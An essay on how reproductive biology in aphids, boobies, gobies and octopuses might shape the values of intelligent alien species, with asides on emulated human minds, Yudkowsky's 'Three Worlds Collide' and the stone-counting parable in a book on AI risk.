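Conflict can also come from small genetic differences. Dagg, in *Genetic conflict within aphid clones*, notes that a female aphid has two X chromosomes and each of her sons gets one. Males of the same clone that carry different X chromosomes therefore have a relatedness below 1. Mutations gradually add other differences. *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant* reports that attacks on extra breeders can make colonies of the clonal ant *Platythyrea punctata* more efficient. But Teseo and colleagues point out that colonies of this species often merge, and that policing is more common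 in genetically mixed ones.

The members of a clone may be peaceful with each other but ruthless toward outsiders, which some clones exploit very effectively. Workers of the Cape honeybee can produce daughters without mating, and one clone of these workers invades the hives of another subspecies, where it lays eggs and leaves the work to its hosts.

### Could a clonal animal become intelligent?

Perhaps one in a thousand known animal species reproduces only asexually, and most of these split off recently from sexual ancestors. Their rarity is puzzling, because a sexual female spends half her effort on sons, so a female who bears only daughters should multiply faster. Asexual lineages apparently arise fairly often and then die out.

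One explanation is a process called *Muller's ratchet*. A clonal mother passes on all her harmful mutations, and her daughters add new ones. If the few lines with the fewest mutations die out by chance, the clone cannot recover them, whereas sex can produce a child with fewer mutations than either parent. In a standard model, the number of individuals with the fewest mutations is

N × e^(−U/s)

where N is the size of the population, U is the average number of new harmful mutations in each newborn, and s is the fraction by which each one reduces its carrier's offspring. Take N as 100,000 and s as 0.1. If U is 0.1, about 37,000 individuals belong to the least damaged group, which is safe from accidents. If U is 1, the group has four or five members and will soon disappear. The next best group then takes its place and is lost in turn.

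On this account, large, slow-breeding animals would have trouble persisting without sex. They tend to have small populations, and in humans U is probably at least 1. An animal clever enough to hold moral views would probably be large and slow to breed, so its lineage seems unlikely to have stayed asexual for the millions of years needed to evolve a complex brain. Bdelloids have lasted tens of millions of years, but they are tiny and numerous, and geneticists have found signs that some of them occasionally exchange genes.

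A species could also become intelligent first and give up sex later. Several species of whiptail lizard are all female, but they inherited their brains and mating behavior from sexual ancestors. Females in captivity still court and mount one another. Intelligent beings that had recently become clonal might keep the loves and rivalries of their sexual ancestors long after these had stopped serving any purpose.

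The most plausible route may be for clones to live together within a species that also reproduces sexually, as soldier aphids do. Among mammals, armadillos of the genus *Dasypus* regularly bear four identical young from one egg, according to *Analysis of molecular mechanism for acceleration of polyembryony*. Adult armadillos mostly live alone and have little chance to help one another. But if an intelligent species bore identical quadruplets that stayed together for life, selection could favour complete devotion within each set of four and ordinary family feeling towards other relatives. Such beings would fall in love with outsiders, and might be unsure whether one sibling or all four were marrying.

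### What identical twins do in games

Identical twins are the only human clones. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and have a relatedness of 1/2, like other siblings, so researchers can compare how the two kinds of twins cooperate.

Many experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate. With typical scores, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 5. The table shows what each choice is worth to a player who adds r times the partner's points to their own.

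| r | If the partner cooperates | If the partner does not | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperating 3, refusing 5 | Cooperating 0, refusing 1 | Refuse |
| 1/2 | Cooperating 4.5, refusing 5 | Cooperating 2.5, refusing 1.5 | Do the opposite of the partner |
| 1 | Cooperating 6, refusing 5 | Cooperating 5, refusing 2 | Cooperate |

Clones who valued points in this way would always cooperate. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs of twins play such a game. The identical twins cooperated more often and more steadily.

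Another experiment had mixed results. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, Loh and Elliott (1998) had 55 pairs of young twins in Singapore pull on an apparatus to win marbles. When the twins had to take turns winning, the fraternal pairs competed more, as expected. When every success rewarded both children, the identical pairs competed markedly more, because they fought over which end of the apparatus to use. Loh and Elliott suggest that identical twins may find it harder to settle which of them is dominant.

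Identical twins could also cooperate well because they think alike. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, pairs of children tried to match each other's answers to questions without consulting. Identical twins matched more often than fraternal twins or unrelated children of the same age raised in the same family. A player who expects a partner to make the same choice has a selfish reason to cooperate, since they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does.

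More fundamentally, these studies are weak evidence about clonal species because identical twins may account for as few as 0.3% of births, so people have had little opportunity to evolve special feelings toward a clone. A twin's affection probably depends on tendencies that evolved toward ordinary siblings. Even if identical twins cooperated no more than other siblings, a species whose ancestors had always lived among clones might behave very differently.

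### Shulman and Hanson on copied minds

Two writers have applied similar reasoning to *emulations*, hypothetical computer models of particular people's brains that would think and act as those people do. An emulation could be copied like any other software, and the copy would have the original's memories and character.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of copied emulations whose members were willing to die for the group. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour, delete that copy and start a fresh one for the next job. Trainers could try different methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. Regular deletion would also stop the copies' values from drifting apart. Emulations that feared deletion would resist these practices and be less productive.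 If competition had pushed wages down to the cost of running an emulation, they could not earn enough to survive.

Shulman thinks some people already have values that would let them accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as connected memories and intentions, rather than being the same person. Someone who agreed might regard being replaced by a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might care so much about a cause that they would die for it repeatedly, as long as another copy could carry on their work.

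Shulman also describes a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's own population. People who each feared a 90% chance of death would be horrified, but a group of copies might accept the losses because it could replace them. The example combines indifference to which copies survive with indifference to outsiders, who fare worst.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines less selfless copies. He calls all the emulated copies of one person a *clan*, and expects its members to trust one another more than identical twins do now. Clans would borrow money, bargain and take legal responsibility as units. Most work would go to *spurs*, copies that do a single task and then end or retire. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than a death.

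Hanson disputes Shulman's larger conclusion in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Copies that do different jobs will learn different things and may come to want different things. Regularly restoring every copy from one original would prevent this, but then none could become as good at its own job as a specialist. Hanson also thinks that contracts and property rights could secure most of the gains Shulman expects. An emulation could agree, before copying itself, that the copy would end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself. But the copy that has to keep the agreement may feel differently when the time comes. Hanson accepts that there would be some selection for copies that accepted their end peacefully, but expects it to be far weaker than selection for total loyalty.

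In another post on Overcoming Bias, he adds that a strongly united clan would cause problems for everyone else. Industrial societies grew partly by weakening family clans, which favoured relatives over better workers and discouraged people from moving. Firms and cities of emulations would therefore watch for clans that favoured their own copies.

### Shared genes and shared memories

Shared genes and shared memories would probably not have the same effect, at least at first. Genes influence how clones treat one another through selection over many generations. A soldier aphid does not have to know that its neighbours are clones, because its ancestors' readiness to fight was enough to spread their genes. A newly copied human would have inherited her tendencies from ancestors who almost never met a clone. If she learned that she was the copy due for deletion, she might be as frightened as the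 original would have been.

Unlike aphids, copies would share memories. Two copies of a doctor would know the same patients and want them to recover, so either could finish the other's work. But identical desires can still conflict, because both copies would want to go home to the same husband. A reader of Hanson's first post made the related point that copies who all believed the individual came first would not make much of a superorganism.

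Shulman offers a way around this problem. Someone who cares only about her own future and is about to become two people has reason to care equally about both. Once they exist, each may care only about herself. The original would therefore want to train them beforehand to care about each other, much as human parents do with their children. If training worked, and the clans that used it outcompeted the rest, copied humans could acquire something like the aphids' loyalty far faster than aphids did.

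Someone can accept that a copy will end and still care about what it goes through. Hanson's emulations are relaxed about spurs but dread having their minds stolen, because a thief could enslave or torture the stolen copy. A clonal species could have similar values if its members could recognise one another's suffering and wanted it to stop. For example, a mother might not mind which of her daughters survived a famine, but still stay up all night to care for one who was ill.

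## Birds and egg-laying fish: parents that lose or kill many of their young

A pair of Nazca boobies, large white seabirds of the eastern Pacific, incubates its eggs for 43 to 50 days and then cares for one chick for five or six months, according to *Female sexual agency and frequent extra-pair copulations, but no extra-pair paternity*. Birds have no womb and do not nurse, yet in most species both parents raise the chicks, which is unusual among mammals. An intelligent species descended from birds might therefore be as devoted to its children as humans. But some booby pairs also hatch a second chick, which almost always dies within days because the first one pushes it out of the nest.

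### Why boobies lay a second egg

*Parent blue-footed boobies suppress siblicidal behavior of offspring* (Lougheed and Anderson, 1999) describes how chicks kill their siblings among Galápagos masked boobies, which biologists now class as Nazca boobies. The older chick, which usually hatched three to seven days earlier, grabs the new one by the head or neck and pushes it out of the shallow nest scrape. This takes a minute or two. The younger chick may then lie within a metre of its family for several days. The parent's presence keeps predators away, but the parent does not rescue the chick, which often dies of exposure.

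The usual explanation is that the second egg is insurance. Anderson's university, Wake Forest, reports that only about 60% of these boobies' eggs hatch, compared with about 90% in other species. A pair with one egg has a 40% chance of hatching nothing. If the two eggs succeed or fail independently, a pair with two has only a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4). In 24% of nests (0.4 × 0.6), the first egg fails and the second hatches. In 36% (0.6 × 0.6), both hatch and one chick dies. About three chicks die this way for every two nests the second egg saves.

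Anderson and Clifford (2001), in *Experimental demonstration of the insurance value of extra eggs*, tested this explanation by adding an egg to some one-egg nests and removing one from some two-egg nests. Pairs that gained an egg raised more chicks to flying age than other one-egg pairs, and pairs that lost an egg raised fewer than other two-egg pairs. The explanation may not cover every species whose chicks kill one another. *Why don't all siblicidal eagles lay insurance eggs?* (1997) reports that two of the explanation's predictions failed in Wahlberg's eagles.

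Insurance explains why parents lay the second egg. Hamilton's rule helps to explain why the older chick kills its sibling and why the parents might sometimes object. Suppose a chick raised alone has a 60% chance of surviving to breed. If both chicks live, they share the food and each has a lower chance, Q. Nazca booby females often mate with other males but apparently have no chicks by them, so the two chicks are full siblings. An older chick that spares its sibling therefore gets its own chance in full plus half its sibling's, or 1.5Q. The parents are equally related to both chicks and get 2Q. Killing benefits the older chick when 1.5Q is below 0.6, and benefits the parents when 2Q is below 0.6. The table uses invented values of Q.

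| Each chick's chance if both live (Q) | Total for the older chick (1.5Q) | Total for the parents (2Q) | Who gains from the killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.90 | Nobody |
| 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.70 | The older chick |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 | The older chick and the parents |

In the middle row, parents would do better to stop the killing, much as mothers in Trivers's theory would do better to stop nursing a toddler who still wants milk.

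Lougheed and Anderson looked for such resistance in blue-footed boobies, which nest beside the Nazca boobies. During brief food shortages, older blue-footed chicks eat less, which leaves more for their siblings. They usually kill their siblings only when a shortage lasts. The researchers swapped broods of two between the species.

| Chicks | Parents | Younger chicks that died by 15 days of age |
|---|---|---|
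| Nazca | Nazca | 25 of 25 |
| Nazca | Blue-footed | 16 of 20 |
| Blue-footed | Nazca | 8 of 20 |
| Blue-footed | Blue-footed | 0 of 17 |

Moving broods between nests of the same species made no difference. Nazca booby chicks killed nestmates more often than blue-footed booby chicks did, whichever species raised them, but chicks of both species killed less often with blue-footed parents. Lougheed and Anderson conclude that blue-footed parents restrain their chicks' early attacks. They did not see how the parents did this, and the shape of the nest could also matter.

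*Parental overproduction allows siblicidal bird to adjust brood size* (Bizberg-Barraza, Rodríguez and Drummond, 2024) analysed 30 years of records from a Mexican colony of blue-footed boobies, where parents do not obviously interfere in their chicks' fights. Both chicks survived to flying age in 60% of two-chick broods. About 90% of the last chick's value to its parents came from broods in which every chick survived, and about 10% from replacing an older chick that had died. A blue-footed pair's last chick is therefore mainly an extra child for a good year, while a Nazca pair's second chick is a replacement in case the first dies.

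### What a booby-like parent might owe each child

A people descended from Nazca boobies might think they owed a second child warmth only until the first had hatched. Descendants of blue-footed boobies might think they owed both children a chance, but that a bad year excused them from anything more. Either people could still care about children in general, since both species spend months feeding the chicks that survive.

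Nazca booby parents will feed a chick in the nest for months, but they seem not to care for the same chick if it is lying half a metre outside. If their intelligent descendants inherited this tendency, one of them might ask why half a metre should matter. She could not answer that food was short, because Lougheed and Anderson note that parents of both species can supply far more than two hatchlings eat. She could say that two chicks might go hungry once they were large, but she could watch the food supply and still warm the chick that was already cold. If she wanted the chick in the nest to be warm for that chick's sake, she would have the same reason to bring the other one back.

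Her neighbours might find this reasoning odd. By the same hatching figures, 84% of two-egg nests hatch at least one chick and 36% hatch two, so about 43% of the birds that grow up in such nests (0.36/0.84) would have killed a sibling in their first days. People with that history would find it hard to treat every such killing as murder. They might regard these early killings as a risk of being born, and still punish anyone who killed a sibling later in life.

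The blue-footed booby records give a stronger reason to doubt that parents value each chick for its own sake. In broods of two, a chick was more likely to die after its sibling had died. Among these surviving siblings, 39% of the first-hatched and 52% of the last-hatched died within six days. Bizberg-Barraza and colleagues suspect that some parents desert a brood that has become too small to justify the effort, since these long-lived birds can breed again. An intelligent parent with this tendency might feel much less bound to an only child than to a promising family. The researchers also suggest that some pairs are poor parents who cannot keep even one chick alive, in which case the deaths would not be evidence about attachment.

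### Aliens who count the stones in their nests

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine another nest-building species in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *iabied misc discussion thread*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, these intelligent aliens care a lot about the exact number of stones in their nests. The book says that most alien species would probably not want a large prime number of stones in every home, because "there are a lot of other directions one could steer". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that powerful AIs built by anything like current methods would likewise not choose a future full of happy, free people, because their preferences would be unlike ours.

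The reader who started the discussion objects that this is only a counting argument. A small target is easier to miss than a large one, but that doesn't show that someone aiming at it will miss. Another reader adds that the argument treats every possible mind as equally likely.

The second objection also applies to evolved species. Adélie penguins build their nests from stones, which keep the eggs out of meltwater, so their descendants might well value a nest with plenty of stones. Whether the number of stones is prime makes no difference to the eggs' safety. Selection does not pick values at random, and it has produced devoted parents in birds, mammals and some fish. The parable is a fair warning against expecting aliens to share a particular human taste. It gives little reason to think they would not care for their young, since caring for young, unlike counting stones, often helps an animal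 leave descendants.

### Fish that eat their own eggs

Most fish lose far more of their young than boobies do. In a stable population, each pair leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed. If a pair produces 10,000 eggs in its lifetime, the other 9,998 die before breeding. Better parenting could not reduce these losses for long unless the fish also laid fewer eggs, because the population would grow until food or space ran out.

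Many fish eat their own eggs, whereas male lions kill cubs that other males have fathered. Biologists call eating one's own offspring *filial cannibalism*, and it is especially common among fish whose fathers guard the eggs. A male common goby, a small fish of European coasts, makes a nest under a mussel shell, and the female leaves right after spawning. He cleans and fans the eggs for 5 to 12 days and drives off predators, but he often eats part of the clutch.

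Vallon, Anthes and Heubel (2016), in *Water mold infection but not paternity induces selective filial cannibalism*, tested whether fathers choose which eggs to eat. In one experiment, they cut each clutch in two and kept one half in weakly salty Baltic water, where a deadly water mould grew on the eggs, and the other in saltier water, which suppressed the mould. They then scraped off all visibly mouldy eggs, removed a similar number from the clean half, and put both halves into a male's nest. A day later, the males had eaten 48.2% of the eggs exposed to mould and 16.6% of the others. These figures exclude one male that ate everything.

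A goby father loses little by eating an infected egg, since it will probably never hatch, and he may stop the mould from spreading. Workers of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* similarly destroy infected pupae before the fungus spreads. But the gobies also ate about a sixth of the eggs from the clean half, which disease control does not readily explain.

Mathematical models suggest other benefits. Davenport, Bonsall and Klug (2019), in *Unconventional Care*, asked whether egg-eating could spread through a population in which no parent did it. In their model, crowded eggs die more often because they share disease or run short of oxygen, and eating some improves the survival of the rest. The death rate of the eggs is

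(d + β + rz) × e^(−sβ)

where d is the death rate from ordinary causes, β is the rate at which the parent eats eggs, rz is the extra death rate from crowding, and s measures how much thinning the clutch helps. In one of their illustrations, d and β are both 0.4 and rz is 0.25. Without cannibalism, the death rate is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. With it, the rate is 1.05 × e^(−0.4s), which is below 0.65 only if s is greater than about 1.2. The parent also gets a meal. At this rate of eating, the model reduces the parent's own death rate by between 18% and 45%, depending on how nourishing the eggs are.

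This formula favors cannibalism, because the last term also reduces the deaths that the eating causes. If thinning prevented only deaths from crowding, it could lower the death rate by at most 0.25, while eating raised it by 0.4. In this example, cannibalism could then be worthwhile only because of the meal. The assumption about crowding is realistic for some fish. *Population-Level Density Dependence Influences the Origin and Maintenance of Parental Care* notes that crowded eggs survive less well in the nests of sand gobies, probably because of disease, and in those of beaugregory damselfish when oxygen is low. Using an earlier model, in *When to care for, abandon, or eat your offspring* (2007), Klug and Bonsall found that no single benefit was essential for filial cannibalism to evolve.

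An intelligent species descended from gobies might try to protect the clutch as a whole and see each egg as replaceable. It might also care little about biological fatherhood. Vallon and colleagues gave some males another male's eggs, and these males ate 33.9% of them, while fathers ate 31.5% of their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups kept caring for the remaining eggs. Members of such a species might believe that whoever holds the nest owes care to the young in it, and see nothing special about adoption.

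### The Babyeaters

Sixteen years before the book about AI, Yudkowsky wrote *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a story with aliens who consider it holy to kill most of their children. He wrote it partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. In the first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human starship meets these aliens, who are crystalline and insect-like, and the crew name them Babyeaters.

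Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young in a season, as fish do. When they were about as clever as chimpanzees, they began to farm crystals for food, formed tribes to defend their land, and kept all the tribe's young together in a pen. A tribe could not grow enough food for all its young. The more children a parent put in the pen, the more of that parent's children were likely to survive, so no parent had a reason to produce fewer. But the tribe as a whole raised more young if the adults ate most of them early and fed the rest properly. Tribes therefore punished any parent who hid a child or spared their own children.

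The emotions that enforced this rule later became the basis of honour, friendship and loyalty. The Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means eating children, and they write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same symbol. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom one survives. The children have full-sized brains, and they talk, protest and scream as adults eat them. Their parents love them, and the Babyeaters consider the act noble because the parents must overcome that love. When the Babyeaters developed the technology to have only one child, they chose not to use it.

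The humans are horrified. When one of them suggests persuading the Babyeaters that they are wrong, the ship's expert on alien minds warns that the aliens have no concept of forgiveness, so they would exterminate themselves if they were convinced. The novelist Peter Watts writes in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew have more trouble than one might expect explaining why eating babies is wrong.

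Because the humans have not attacked them, the Babyeaters assume that humans are decent people who also eat their young. In most Babyeater science fiction, aliens eat their children too, and wise elders explain that no species could learn to cooperate otherwise. A few stories feature monsters who spare their children, breed like bacteria, fight constantly and hate beauty, and the heroes have to exterminate them.

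The story illustrates well how two species can share ideas of duty and sacrifice but apply them to opposite acts. It is less convincing as biology. Each parent would gain by eating the neighbours' children and hiding its own, so the system depends on adults who punish cheats, and anyone who will not punish, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Honeybee workers do police one another, but they destroy other workers' eggs and try to keep their own. The Babyeaters' ancestors could have avoided the problem by having each family feed its own young separately. Yudkowsky has conceded that he chose the aliens first and fitted the evolutionary explanation to them.

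A more serious difficulty is that selection can produce the same result without any ideal. Nazca booby parents do nothing while one chick kills another, and a goby father may eat some of his eggs only because he is hungry and dislikes mouldy ones. Hoopoes, birds that nest in holes, are closer to the story. Baron et al. (2024) found that hoopoe mothers given extra food laid about one more egg each. When the researchers added a late-hatching egg to a nest, the chicks ate more of their siblings and more chicks fledged, although none of the added chicks survived. Hoopoe mothers therefore seem to gain by producing some young as food for the others. This can work without the mother approving of it, as long as the older chicks are hungry and she leaves them alone.

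Selection would also be unlikely to favor parents who loved children they were about to kill. Parents who became attached only after the cull would kill more reliably and need less policing. Growing a hundred full-sized brains to eat 99 of them would waste much food, even if the adults recovered some of it. So the most likely outcome is a species that hardly notices the early deaths and loves the survivors. If such a species learned to limit its births, its parents might give up the killing with relief, or without thinking about it, whereas the Babyeaters keep it because they have come to value the sacrifice itself.

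Such an ideal could still arise through culture. Jews, Christians and Muslims have long honoured Abraham for being willing to sacrifice a son he loved, although God stopped him, so people can admire someone who overcomes parental love for a higher purpose. A fish-like species that loved its young before the cull, and could not yet control its births, might find comfort in a religion that called the killing noble. The high death rate would then lead to the ideal only indirectly, by making the species need that comfort.

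### Child deaths and grief in human families

Humans also lost many of their children until recently. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) collected figures from historical societies and found that, on average, about a quarter of infants died in their first year and almost half of all children died before adulthood. Modern hunter-gatherers had similar rates. If losing children often made parents care little about them, most parents in history would have cared little about their children.

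The historian Philippe Ariès argued in 1960 that parents in earlier centuries could not let themselves become too attached to children they would probably lose. Montaigne, the sixteenth-century French essayist, seems to fit this view. Five of his six daughters died in infancy, and he wrote that he had lost "two or three" children with regret but without great distress. But the historian Linda Pollock examined hundreds of British and American diaries and autobiographies for *Forgotten Children* (1983) and found parents grieving throughout the four centuries she covered. Her evidence comes mainly from people educated enough to keep diaries.

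Charles and Emma Darwin lost three of their ten children. After their daughter Mary died at three weeks in 1842, Emma wrote that their sorrow was nothing to what it would have been if the baby had lived longer and suffered more. When Annie died at ten, Charles wrote a long account of her within days. In his autobiography, 25 years later, he wrote that thinking of her could still bring tears to his eyes. Frequent loss did not harden him, but his family's grief seems to have depended on how long they had known the child.

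The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes described a harsher case in *Death Without Weeping* (1992). In a very poor town in north-east Brazil, mothers showed little sorrow when weak babies died, and some had stopped trying to save them. She thought they held back their love until a child seemed likely to live. Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who worked in the same region, had disputed this view in 1988. They found mothers going to great lengths to get treatment for sick babies. Many believed that a dead baby became an angel whose wings would be too wet to fly if its mother cried, so a mother who did not weep might still be grieving.

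On this evidence, parents who often lose children can become attached later or express grief differently, but they usually still care about the children they have come to know. However, humans have never lost close to 99.98% of their born children, and nobody could come to know 10,000 eggs individually. The loss of embryos is a closer human parallel. By many estimates, about half of human embryos die before birth, most of them before the woman knows she is pregnant. Few people mourn these embryos or campaign to save them, even among those who believe an embryo has the same moral status as a child.

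A people descended from fish might regard their eggs this way and still be devoted to the few young they raised. The timing of the deaths would matter more than their number. Parents would have no one in particular to miss if most of their young died as eggs. But if the young died after learning to talk, as in Yudkowsky's story, parents who had lived with them would probably grieve even if they believed the deaths were right.

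## Octopuses: intelligence without family or lasting society

An octopus mother usually breeds only once, unlike a goby father, which can eat some of his eggs and breed again. She guards her clutch, typically without feeding, and dies around the time it hatches. *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period of Any Animal* (Robison, Seibel and Drazen, 2014) reports that this care lasts one to three months in most shallow-water species, but that a deep-sea female followed off California stayed with her eggs for 53 months.

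Young octopuses never know either parent. In many species the hatchlings are a few millimetres long and drift in open water for weeks, so they settle far from their siblings. Many shallow-water octopuses live only a year or two, while *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* gives an estimated 7 to 10 years for some cold-water and deep-sea species. Most adults live alone, and they sometimes eat each other.

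Octopuses nevertheless learn quickly and solve problems. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains for their body size than open-water species. Group-living species did not have larger brains than solitary ones, and may have slightly smaller ones. These are only correlations, and sorting species into "solitary" and "gregarious" is crude. But the results suggest that a lineage can evolve intelligence through finding hidden food and escaping predators, with little contribution from social life.

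### Arms with their own neurons

A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues showed that an arm cut off from the brain still extended normally when they stimulated it. But the brain can also guide an arm. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to steer one arm through a transparent maze by sight.

Adrian Tchaikovsky's novel *Children of Ruin* (2019) imagines intelligent octopuses built on this plan. The central brain has moods and desires, and the arms work out how to satisfy those desires without the brain knowing how they do it. These octopuses make and break alliances as their feelings change.

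Even if an octopus's arms could think, they would have no evolutionary reason to compete with one another the way honeybee workers do, because they have the same genes and can reproduce only through the one body. Arms that can act on their own might instead affect ideas of responsibility. An octopus-like person whose arm took a neighbour's food might feel about it as a human feels about something done while sleepwalking. Octopuses also regrow lost arms, so their descendants might consider cutting off someone's arm a fairly minor assault.

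### Missing family, friends and traditions

An octopus's neighbours are usually unrelated to it, so under Hamilton's rule, selection does not favour making sacrifices for them or sparing a smaller one that would make a good meal. Basava and colleagues found reports of at least occasional cannibalism in 21 of their 79 species, and had no data for most of the others. According to *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, cannibalism is more likely when the animals differ in size and food is short. An octopus that attacked another of its own size would risk injury.

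The brooding mother is the exception, since she has no later brood to stay alive for. Her care for the eggs depends on the optic gland, a small organ near the brain. *First known observations of brooding, development, and hatching of fertilized eggs* describes classic experiments in which surgeons removed the gland from brooding females. The females resumed feeding, abandoned their eggs and lived longer.

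An intelligent mother who knew this could choose the operation. According to the same paper, common octopus embryos can develop without a mother's care in artificial conditions, so with the right equipment she might save both herself and her eggs. Her neighbours might welcome this as the cure for a fatal disease, or they might think she had abandoned the one duty they all recognised. Either way, she would have no child to explain her choice to. Because nobody would know who their relatives were, family loyalty among adults would hardly exist, and honouring one's parents would be of only historical interest.

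Friendship between unrelated animals can evolve through exchanged favours. If a favour costs the giver c and is worth b to the receiver, and w is the chance that the receiver will later return it in kind, then giving pays when

wb > c

This is Hamilton's rule with w in place of r. A favour that takes 1 unit from the giver and provides 3 to the recipient benefits the giver overall only if w is above 1/3. For two octopuses that meet once on a reef and live for another six months, w will seldom be that high, so selection should not give them much gratitude or much interest in a stranger's character. A reputation would be even less useful, since it requires neighbours who remember what an animal did to another.

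Minds descended from octopuses might feel sexual jealousy even without families. *Breaking Boundaries*, a 2026 study, notes that males of some species guard a mate or follow her persistently. But octopus fathers don't care for their young, so their descendants might fight over mates without valuing fidelity.

### Curiosity, dens and pain

Other octopus tendencies don't depend on society. Octopuses find much of their food by poking their arms into holes, so selection should favour curiosity about what might be inside. That curiosity can persist when they aren't hungry. In 1999 Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson gave a floating pill bottle to eight giant Pacific octopuses, and two of them repeatedly blew it across the tank with jets of water, which the researchers interpreted as play. An octopus-like people might value discovery highly but see little point in telling others what they found.

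They might also have strong views about homes. An octopus has no shell, and a den protects it while it rests. Common octopuses dig dens in soft seabeds, according to *Bivalve Shell Utilization by Juvenile Octopus vulgaris in Sandy Substrates*, and usually shelter by day. A rule that nobody may enter an occupied den would suit solitary people, since each gains by being left alone. They would have less use for rules of inheritance, and a dead owner's den would go to whoever moved in.

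Pain would matter to them too. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses in one arm with dilute acid. The octopuses then avoided the chamber where they had felt its effects, and came to prefer one where a local anaesthetic had relieved the pain. This is good evidence that octopuses dislike pain and don't merely flinch from it. An octopus-like thinker would therefore have at least one firm starting point for ethics, that its own suffering is bad.

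### Crowded dens in Jervis Bay

At two sites in Jervis Bay, Australia, gloomy octopuses live close together because food is plentiful and shelter nearby is scarce. *In the line of fire* (Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 21 hours of video from one of these sites in 2015, when roughly ten octopuses were present. It counted 1,543 interactions, including fights, matings and reaches of an arm toward another octopus. Ten animals make 45 possible pairs, so if interactions were evenly spread, each pair had about 34 in less than a day of film, which suggests that w could be high here.

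The octopuses also threw shells, silt or algae, gathering the material in their arms and blowing it out with a jet of water from the siphon, the tube they use for swimming. Of 102 throws, 17 hit another octopus. Many throws were clearly den cleaning, and an octopus that cleans its den while watching a neighbour may hit the neighbour by accident.

Several details suggest that some throws were deliberate. Octopuses usually threw from between their two front arms, and 11 of 84 such throws hit another octopus. When they threw from a different position, which changes the angle, 6 of 14 throws hit one. They also threw silt more often during social encounters than when cleaning. In a later recording, from 2016, a female threw material ten times, and five of the throws hit a neighbouring male who had tried several times to mate with her. He ducked four times, at first after she released the silt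 and later while she was still preparing to throw.

Godfrey-Smith and colleagues never saw an octopus throw something back after being hit, and some throws in tense encounters went into empty space. Two females made two-thirds of the throws, so the figures may reflect those two as much as the species. Still, the male seems to have learned what to expect from his neighbour. Crowding may be enough to make octopuses keep track of one another, though they mostly use the information to avoid trouble.

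Some other species are more sociable. Edsinger, Pnini and colleagues (2020), in *Social tolerance in Octopus laqueus*, used den sharing to measure tolerance in a small tropical octopus that lives at close quarters in the wild, and took 45 daily measurements in aquariums. Caldwell, Ross and colleagues (2015), in *Behavior and Body Patterns of the Larger Pacific Striped Octopus*, kept 24 adults of a species in which mating pairs may share a den and females lay eggs over an extended period. Such a pair is the closest thing to a household known in octopuses, though these animals were captive.

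Edsinger and Dölen (2018) made larger claims on weaker evidence in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*. They reported that four octopuses spent more time near a caged male after a dose of MDMA (ecstasy), which makes people more sociable. If the effect were real, it would suggest that octopuses have some of the machinery for enjoying company but rarely use it.

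Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) replied in a commentary on the paper that no octopus had received a placebo. Three of the four had already taken part in another test, and may have learned that a caged male was harmless. Edsinger and Dölen also used these three octopuses' results from that earlier test as their baseline, without saying so. They described octopuses on MDMA pressing their undersides against the cage, but octopuses also do this to objects. The experiment therefore gives very little reason to expect hidden friendliness in octopuses.

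### Hunting with fish

The day octopus of the Indian and Pacific Oceans cooperates better with fish than with other octopuses. For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024), Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues filmed 13 hunts in the Red Sea, each with one octopus and several fish. Goatfish did most of the exploring, while the octopus mainly determined whether the group moved on. If the octopus stayed put, the fish turned back, because they needed its arms to flush prey out of the coral.

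The octopus probably gains as well. It catches prey by spreading the skin between its arms over a piece of coral. An octopus alone did this about 7.6 times in 100 seconds, for 4.6 seconds each time. With one kind of goatfish present, it did so only 2.4 times, but for 13.8 seconds each time. In a field experiment, octopuses spent longer over structures that contained food, so the longer attempts suggest that the goatfish were leading the octopus to prey.

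Sometimes the octopus punches a fish with one arm. *Octopuses punch fishes during collaborative interspecific hunting events* (Sampaio, Seco and colleagues, 2020) describes eight punches. After some, the octopus went straight for the prey, which makes the punch look like ordinary competition. When the octopus did not try to catch anything afterwards, the paper suggests that the punch might be spite, or a punishment that makes the fish a better partner later.

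The 2024 study found that octopuses mostly punched blacktip groupers, which lie in wait and contribute little to the search. Punches were also rarer when the group covered more ground. This fits the punishment of freeloaders, but an octopus might equally want to drive away a competitor that finds nothing. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow a punched fish and see whether it then helped more with the search, which nobody seems to have done.

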